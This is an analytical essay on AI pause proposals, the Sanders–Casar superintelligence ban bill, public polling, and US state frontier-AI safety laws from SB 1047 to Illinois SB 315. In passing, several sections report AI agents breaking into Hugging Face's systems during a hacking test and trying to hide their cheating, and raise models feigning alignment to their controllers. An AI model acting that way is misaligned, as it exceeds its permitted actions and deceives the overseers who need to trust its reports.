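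No leading lab paused and no government imposed a moratorium. The proposed pause was narrower than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that labs could continue other research and keep existing products on the market. The letter did not define "more powerful", so a lab could have trained a smaller, more efficient model and claimed to comply.

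### The statement of October 2025

The institute's next major appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, replaced the six-month limit with two conditions. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project, according to the institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

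The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition is met, what law would impose the prohibition, or who would enforce it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is acceptable because the aim is to show how many people object to building superintelligence. He reads the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. On that reading, a company could keep training ordinary models, and how much the prohibition restricted it would depend on how near superintelligence is. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2050 could sign without wanting any lab to change its plans this year.

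This vagueness helped attract an unusually wide range of signatories. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex had joined Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They numbered 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote, and the Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015, more than four times as many as signed the 2023 letter.

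### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His earlier bill to halt data-centre construction cited the campaigners' 2023 letter and 2025 statement, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*.

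Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person. If he was right, the first definition could have outlawed a product already on sale. The press release of 23 September, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that *exceeds* humans across *most* domains, or that is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

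Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, that day, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until that department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (further train) a covered model, or deploy one that was not yet public. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing such a model and get approval before releasing it.

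The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. A strict official could conclude that existing models already meet the deception criterion, since OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face attack.

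| Version | What would have to stop | Until when | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The labs, or governments if the labs did not act |
| Statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not specified |
| Sanders–Casar bill, the pause | Training, modifying or fine-tuning models above 10²⁵ operations | The new department is fully staffed and has issued rules | Department of Artificial Intelligence |
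| Sanders–Casar bill, the ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Permanently | The same department; prison terms of up to 20 years |

Some employees of the affected companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona was among the original House sponsors.

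Others who share the fear were more cautious about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that he wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would instruct the government to seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would not depend on one.

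The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. In November the Democrats won both chambers, and the next day Ansari demanded that the party put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Sanders then asked the new majority for the same two measures. But unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump could also veto it. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes.

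### What a pause would buy, and what it might cost

In 2023, long before Congress took an interest in pausing AI, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate on the question among people who all thought AI dangerous. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's account on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that nobody could be found to defend a six-month pause, though many participants had signed the letter calling for one. Alexander calls the letter a watered-down compromise that people signed to support something else. He adds that the labs probably needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so they could have paused without delaying anything.

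Supporters of a pause mainly want to give governments time to prepare and alignment researchers time to catch up with AI systems. These researchers work on making the systems pursue the goals people intend. Opponents have made three main arguments in reply.

The first objection is that careful developers would lose their lead to careless rivals, because the companies that worry most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause. The same goes for countries. This is a strong argument against a voluntary pause but a weaker one against a law, which binds all American companies and leaves only foreign competition to worry about. Some company heads have said that competition stops them from pausing. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too,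 and reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had also paused.

Opponents also warn of a compute overhang. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so when it ended, developers would rush to train models on the better hardware. AI would then advance in one jump instead of small steps, leaving less chance to find faults in weaker systems first. But the size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, as in the usual version of Moore's law, the same budget buys about 19 per cent more after six months and nearly six times as much after five years. Companies might also stockpile chips, which would make the jump larger, though investors may not keep paying for hardware that nobody is allowed to use. The argument is therefore weak against the pause proposed in the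 2023 letter and much stronger against one lasting several years. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the department could reduce the jump by approving larger models one step at a time.

The third argument is that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause, said that theorising before such models existed had led the field into dead ends that still confuse researchers. Daniel Filan, another participant, replied that Nick Bostrom had got some things right in his early work and had even described something like the direction later research took.

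Belrose's point was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Researchers can still study existing models during a pause in training, but in 2023 those models were fairly tame. Researchers can now study agents that broke into another company's systems and concealed what they were doing, behaviour that early theorists could only imagine. The Sanders–Casar bill revives the objection in another form, however, because many safety experiments involve fine-tuning a model to see how its behaviour changes. As The Standard describes it, the bill would forbid fine-tuning covered models until the department was ready. Its sponsors could fix this by exempting safety research, although officials would then have to decide which research counts.

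Belrose also thought that alignment was going fairly well, since developers had taught language models to refuse racist requests. Other participants answered that this did not prove the models were aligned, because a model could learn to say nice things to the people who control it while keeping different goals. David Manheim, who favours strong regulation, concluded from the debate that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. Optimists about alignment opposed a pause, and he thought most pessimists were open to evidence that a particular system was safe.

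### The surgical pause

Some participants accepted much of this criticism and proposed what Alexander calls a surgical pause. Under this plan, development would continue until just before AI becomes dangerous, so that researchers have the best possible models to study. It would then stop for slightly less time than the careful developers' lead. If China were two years behind, the pause would last a little under two years. The leading lab could in principle do this alone, but it could gain more time if its rivals and governments joined in.

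Nobody knows how long the lead is or when AI will become dangerous. Alexander notes that supporters recommend caution about both, but caution uses up most of the benefit. Suppose the lead is two years, give or take one, so a careful planner pauses for only one year. Suppose too that the planner cannot predict to within a year when AI will become dangerous, and so starts the pause a year early. In the worst case, the pause ends just as the danger begins.

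A surgical pause also requires someone to decide when it should start. If the leading lab decides, the people with the most to lose from a pause will choose whether to have one. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement of the bill, quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if it outran their safeguards, and says none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour those promises. In theory, the surgical pause is the best answer to the three objections, but it works only if a government or an independent body can recognise the right moment and act on it.

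### Regulators, total stops and pauses that never end

Manheim preferred to pause until governments had built a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. The new regulator would approve small models quickly and test the most powerful ones for dangerous abilities. The Sanders–Casar pause closely resembles this proposal. Alexander expects such a regulator to block too much, as he says American nuclear regulators have done since 1975, with no major accidents and almost no new plants. People who fear extinction might accept such strict regulation. But a regulator offers no protection if a model can deceive its testers or is dangerous even inside a test laboratory, which is why Eliezer Yudkowsky's circle wants a total stop.

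A total stop would become harder to enforce every year. As chips improve and training methods become more efficient, smaller and smaller computers can train advanced AI, until governments would have to police ordinary laptops. Alexander tested this in 2023 with an online model that forecast when AI would transform the world. By severely restricting everyone's access to computing power, he could delay the forecast date from 2040 to 2070, but no further. Thirty years would be a great gain for someone who otherwise expects AI to kill them, but Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent. He also thought it more likely than not that a world without AI would suffer a catastrophe or severe decline within a century. These estimates are guesses, and he was still willing to support short, well-timed pauses.

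Belrose expected a pause to have bad effects even if governments enforced it. Some developers would work in secret on hardware in countries that had not paused, and the least cautious researchers would join foreign labs. Other governments would invest heavily to get ahead, and their progress would set a deadline for ending the pause. The decision to lift it would become a culture war that had little to do with the state of safety research.

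Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried that nobody would ever lift the pause. He pointed to supposedly temporary bans that became permanent, such as the one on nuclear tests above ground. The Sanders–Casar bill is open to this objection because its pause ends only when the department is fully staffed and has written its rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with friends of the industry.

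Both sides can cite historical precedents. Gerald Monroe, a sceptic, noted that many countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them. Manheim replied that more would have done so without treaties, and that governments had successfully banned human cloning and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The cloning ban is the better parallel in one respect, since it stopped a technology before anyone had built an industry on it, but AI companies and their investors have far more money to lose.

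### The campaigners and the charge of dishonesty

Effective altruists had usually worked quietly with companies and officials. In the 2023 debate, Holly Elmore argued for appealing to the public instead, because voters in most Western countries already disliked AI. She was then leading protests outside Meta's San Francisco office, and she later ran the American branch of PauseAI. The group, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises demonstrations and gets volunteers to lobby their representatives. In November 2026, campaigners held a March Against AI Extinction in London.

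MIRI has also moved from technical research to persuasion. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made their case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty that would halt the race to superintelligence.

ControlAI, a London campaign group, concentrates on politicians. Its staff brief members of both houses of the British Parliament and ask them to back a public statement. More than 100 had done so by December 2025. The statement warns that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. ControlAI also wants a ban on superintelligence, but the statement does not call for one, so backing it is evidence of support for regulation, not for a ban.

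Campaigners for a halt have accused other safety advocates of hiding their beliefs. In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe described people who think progress towards human-level AI should stop but publicly support something milder, because they consider a stop politically impossible and want officials to take them seriously. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, even if everything such people say is true. They argued that it is also self-defeating, because a politician who hears only moderate proposals concludes that few experts want a stop. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more dangerous. They complained that Amodei had used it to make a moratorium look extreme.

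Commenters objected that supporting a second-best policy is not lying, since someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. Another commenter asked whether most people at the labs and the big funders believed in a stop at all, arguing that the accusation misrepresents real disagreement as secret agreement.

The 2023 debate supports that last reply. People who said publicly that AI might destroy the world also argued, publicly and in detail, that a pause would make things worse. The accusation fits company heads better. One commenter recalled that at a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator asked Sam Altman about his earlier remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman first talked about jobs and, when pressed, said his worst fear was "significant harm to the world". The same commenter thought Amodei had said on a podcast that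 the chance of disaster was between 10 and 25 per cent but had not mentioned this in his Senate testimony.

Some concealment may continue. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that the whole industry needed to leave its "default path". Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out to his followers that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so.

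### Slowing down is popular, stopping is not

Pollsters have asked Americans about several versions of the demand, and majorities support the milder ones. In 2023 YouGov polling for the AI Policy Institute, 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow down AI development and 63 per cent wanted regulation to aim at preventing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban, so it is better evidence of support for the 2025 statement than for Sanders's bill.

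| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, 2023 | Slowing down AI development | 72% prefer it |
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, 2023 | Regulation that aims to prevent superintelligence | 63% want it |
| Verasight, summer 2025 | A temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% support it |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Superhuman AI | 64% say not until proven safe, or never |
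| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing down AI development | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | Stopping AI completely | Very few want it |

In the 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent called a slowdown a good thing, compared with 72 per cent support for slowing down in 2023. But about a third of the 2026 sample was unsure or gave no answer, and 81 per cent of those with an opinion favoured a slowdown, so the drop does not show that slowing down has lost support.

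Most people in the CBS News poll wanted AI slowed but not stopped. CBS News explains that most think the United States needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China, and that many hope for medical discoveries. Slowing down while staying ahead of China is hard unless China slows down too. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73 per cent thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent to stay ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times. That result is good for the campaigners, but the wording may have helped, since few people like to choose against "safely and responsibly".

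Opposition to stopping AI hurts the bill less than it seems to, because Sanders and Casar do not propose to stop AI altogether. People could keep using existing chatbots, and Casar says he is excited about medical breakthroughs. But opponents will call the bill a ban on AI, and Trump has made that easier by ordering officials to call all AI "super intelligence". Voters who adopt his term may think a ban on superintelligence would take away ChatGPT.

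The larger problem for those who want a halt is that many weaker policies would also count as slowing down. A senator who votes for safety tests that delay each new model by a month can claim to have done what the 55 per cent asked for. MIRI would regard that as nearly useless. Campaigners could win more support by asking only for a slowdown, but if they admit only in private that they want a halt, they are doing what Leahy and Gabe condemned.

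The 2025 statement offers the campaigners a way round this, because it requires strong public support before anyone builds superintelligence. Instead of needing a majority for stopping AI, they need only show that there is no strong majority for building superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent figure suggests that there is not.

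## State safety laws for AI developers, from SB 1047 to Illinois SB 315

Members of the movement who prefer regulating AI development to halting it have had more success, though mainly in state legislatures. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release their largest models if they posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws, which mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and follow them.

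### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would only have risen with inflation.

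Many of the duties applied before training began. The developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test whether the model, or a modified version of it, could cause a "critical harm". It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could ask for the full one.

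Before release, the developer had to assess the model, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it internally except to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law.

A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy the developer controlled. The protocol had to say when the company would do this, and the company had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, so a company could publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without needing a way to recall them.

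SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. Developers would not have been responsible for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

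The attorney general would have enforced these requirements by suing. He could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million. He could have sought them only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise his main remedy would have been an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it.

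### What changed after Anthropic's requests

Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee in July that it would commit to supporting the bill only if legislators accepted all its amendments. It objected most to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue over a poor safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic had spent months writing its own plan and still found many ambiguities when first applying it to a product. It argued that officials who had never built a frontier model might well require the wrong precautions. It wanted each company to decide what its plan contained, and the state to punish companies that had no plan or lied about theirs. Under its proposal, a company would also share liability for a catastrophe if a defective plan had contributed to it.

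Anthropic was offering to accept more responsibility than most manufacturers have. A laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its laptop to plan an attack, so nobody would blame it for the attack. But Anthropic reasoned that an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help, and so has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

Wiener amended the bill in August and accepted about half of the requests.

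| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division, a proposed new state regulator | Division dropped, though a nine-member Board of Frontier Models remained |
| Far less enforcement before harm occurs | Penalties mostly limited to harm or imminent threats; injunctions possible at any time |
| Courts to consider the quality of a company's safety plan | Accepted |
| No mention of perjury | Accepted |
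| No rules on the pricing of computing power and AI models | Accepted |
| 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours | Rejected |
| No duty on cloud providers to identify customers | Rejected |
| Whistleblower rules for employees only, not contractors | Rejected |
| No open-ended category of critical harm | Rejected |

The legal standard also weakened. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* explains that developers would have to take "reasonable care" to avoid catastrophe, whereas the earlier text required "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause one. Under the new wording, a company that took sensible precautions would have complied even if its model caused a disaster. But the final bill moved the start of independent audits up to 2026, from the 2028 date given in an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee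 on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It most valued the requirement that companies be honest about their safety plans and test results, since nothing then prevented them from misleading the public. It still worried about the audits, because auditors would have to judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care", a vague standard in a field with few settled practices.

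Anthropic's approach is attractive if catastrophes are bad but survivable. A company that expects to pay for the damage from a cyberattack has a reason to prevent it, and it knows more about its models than any official does. But the approach offers little to people who fear extinction, and even a smaller disaster could cost more than the company owns.

### Supporters and opponents

The bill's sponsors had different political backgrounds. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the campaign group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. Teri Olle, the last group's director, presented the bill as a way to hold Big Tech accountable for its "unchecked power". Geoffrey Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth", and Yoshua Bengio defended the bill in Fortune. Elon Musk, who runs xAI,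 said in late August that California should probably pass it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, also endorsed it.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although its staff had warned about the dangers the bill addressed. The company said it supported federal regulation (OpenAI, 2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* reports that he too would have preferred a federal law, and probably wouldn't have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted. But he said Congress had passed no major technology regulation since the 1990s apart from its TikTok ban.

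Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", wrote that the bill would harm American innovation. She had a commercial interest in AI policy, since her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Li and other critics feared for open-source AI, where developers publish a model's weights for anyone to use and change. These developers cannot stop others from removing the safeguards. Under the amended bill, anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model could become responsible for the result, but the original developer might still have been responsible for less expensive changes.

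Fellow Democrats were probably the opponents who helped Newsom most. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill ill informed, and eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom opposing it. Two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), then explained to the Assembly's speaker why the amendments had not satisfied them.

Lofgren and Eshoo argued that the science was too immature to support a law like SB 1047, because researchers still disagreed about definitions and had few reliable tests. They were right about the science, but Anthropic concluded from the same fact that the law should let companies choose their own methods. Lofgren and Eshoo also wanted the government to control the physical tools needed to make weapons, which would help against bioterrorism but not against cyberattacks.

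Their stronger argument was that if California restricted the release of an open model, someone in another state could publish it and Californians could download it. A state law has much more influence over a company that wants to sell in California than over an anonymous developer who gives a model away.

Lofgren and Eshoo also feared that the bill would entrench large companies. Supporters had replied that only the richest developers would have to comply, but Lofgren and Eshoo saw that as part of the danger, because a regulator that oversees only a few companies may come to depend on them. The final text gives their concern some support. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how its safety plan compared with those of similar developers, so the leading companies would have helped set the standard for one another. Still, OpenAI opposed the bill,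 which suggests that the company did not expect the bill to protect it.

### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he accepted much of the supporters' case, agreeing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and might have to act without Congress.

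He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost rather than the risk they posed. Smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, he said, and a law that ignored them might give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

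Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe the first of these reasons. He pointed out that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that also covered smaller models. Newsom's other complaint applies better to software that decides who gets a loan than to the dangers Wiener had in mind. The danger of a general chatbot does not depend on the setting for which the company sold it, since the same chatbot can help a student with chemistry homework and help someone else make a nerve agent.

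Newsom did not make a better argument against the threshold, which is that the bill set a fixed $100 million minimum while training keeps getting cheaper. If the cost of building a model with a given ability halved every year, a developer could match a $400 million model for $100 million two years later and fall outside the law. The legislature could have corrected this with an amendment, so it was a weak reason to reject the whole bill.

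Newsom began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Fear of driving them away may have influenced him more than his technical objections did. He then asked a group of researchers, including Li, to propose better rules.

### How Californians seemed both for and against

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety's political arm, said the "vast majority of Californians" supported SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had a poll in which more people were against it than for it. The two sides had described the bill very differently.

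| Who commissioned the 2024 poll | What respondents read or heard | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | A proposal to make companies test AI models for safety risks | 77% | – | – |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | Companies that develop advanced AI must run safety tests, and are liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to take precautions | 65% | 25% | 10% |
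| California Chamber of Commerce | A new state agency would decide how companies may develop AI; small start-ups could pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying bureaucrats; companies might leave and take jobs with them | 28% | 46% | 26% |

The results are compatible if many people had no settled view. Suppose everyone who supported the bill after the Chamber's description would also have supported it after the AI Policy Institute's, and everyone who opposed it after the institute's would also have opposed it after the Chamber's. Then 28 per cent would have supported the bill under either description, 25 per cent would have opposed it under either, and at least 37 per cent (65 minus 28) would have supported it under only one. This is only an illustration, since the pollsters questioned different samples, but it shows how a large part of the public could join either side.

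The Chamber's question was more misleading than the supporters' descriptions, which were accurate but left out the costs. A company that spends over $100 million on computing power for one model is not a small start-up, and the final bill reserved the largest fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

Together, the polls suggest that Californians liked the idea of safety testing but that opponents could have turned many of them against this bill. None of the polls measured how much voters cared about the issue, so they gave Newsom little reason to think a veto would lose him votes.

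### The laws that passed

Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, based on the recommendations of Newsom's expert group. The bill requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report their most serious incidents, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from Senator Scott Wiener's office. An early version passed the state Senate 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

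Anthropic supported SB 53 outright, along with unions and safety groups. The Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it was amended, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Late changes kept companies' risk assessments of the models they use internally from the public. Only state officials receive summaries of them. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto of SB 1047.

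New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the first version forbade the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to remove the ban on release, cut the fines to a tenth, and bring the rest close to California's law. (Its sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, then ran for Congress.)

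Illinois's SB 315 added a requirement for independent audits. The state Senate passed it 52 to 5 (*Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*, 2026), and the House passed it unanimously (Varona, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the three state laws very similar apart from the audits.

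| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100m | Frontier developers with revenue above $500m | As in California | As in California |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company writes, publishes and follows its own | As in California | As in California, from 2028 |
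| Ban on release if risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10%, later 30%, of computing cost | $1m | $1m, later $3m | $1m, later $3m |
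| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with parts from 2028 |

Under the version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied and describes any material departures from the rules. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

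An auditor in Illinois mainly checks whether a company has the plan the law requires and follows it. A company with a lax plan can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. SB 1047's auditors would also have had to consider whether the company had taken reasonable care, which is harder to judge but closer to what the public wants to know. In either case, auditors have little to measure against. Arnold and Toner wrote in 2024 that developers almost always assessed the risks of their own models, mostly through improvised attempts to make the models misbehave, which outsiders could not reproduce.

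The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. In the Illinois Senate's text, an incident counts if it involves death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a danger to more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody died. The agents tried to hide what they were doing, but they were taking part in a hacking test, so lawyers could dispute whether the law required a report. SB 1047 would have covered such an attack more clearly, because its definition included a model doing something its user had not asked for, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

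### A first step or a weak substitute

People in the movement who support these laws see them as the start of a regulatory system. The Illinois law will give officials some of the information they need to regulate AI companies. Developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which may be more capable than any model on sale. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers must also pay fees to cover the cost of administering the law, so the state's emergency management agency should be able to hire people who understand the summaries.

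The law also protects people outside Illinois. Dougherty (2026) reports legislators' estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market. A company is unlikely to write separate safety plans for different states, which is why Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws together as a de facto national standard. Congress could still override them, and opponents of state regulation have been trying to persuade it to do so.

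Those who want a halt can reply that legislators have dropped the most useful parts, above all the ban on dangerous releases. No official in any of the three states has the power to stop a model before release. The fines are also small. The Illinois maximum of $3 million is 0.6 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the main rules. A developer that expects to gain billions from being first could treat such a fine as a minor expense. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security applies better to these laws than to the bill he vetoed.

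Whether weak laws use up political will is harder to judge. The unanimous vote in the Illinois House suggests that SB 315 used up little of it. Illinois also adopted audits only nine months after Newsom signed a law without them, which is some evidence that one law makes the next easier to pass. But legislators have limited time for AI, and those who have voted for a law with "safety" in its title can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem. If the movement's groups each ask for a different policy, legislators will probably choose the one that takes the least political effort.

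Anthropic warned in 2024 that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the whole effort to prevent catastrophe, and thought SB 1047's supporters had noticed this too late. Narrower bills later passed, which is consistent with that warning. But SB 1047 may have helped them pass. Without it, Newsom might never have convened the experts whose proposals became SB 53, and companies that had not seen a stricter bill reach the governor might have fought a disclosure law harder.

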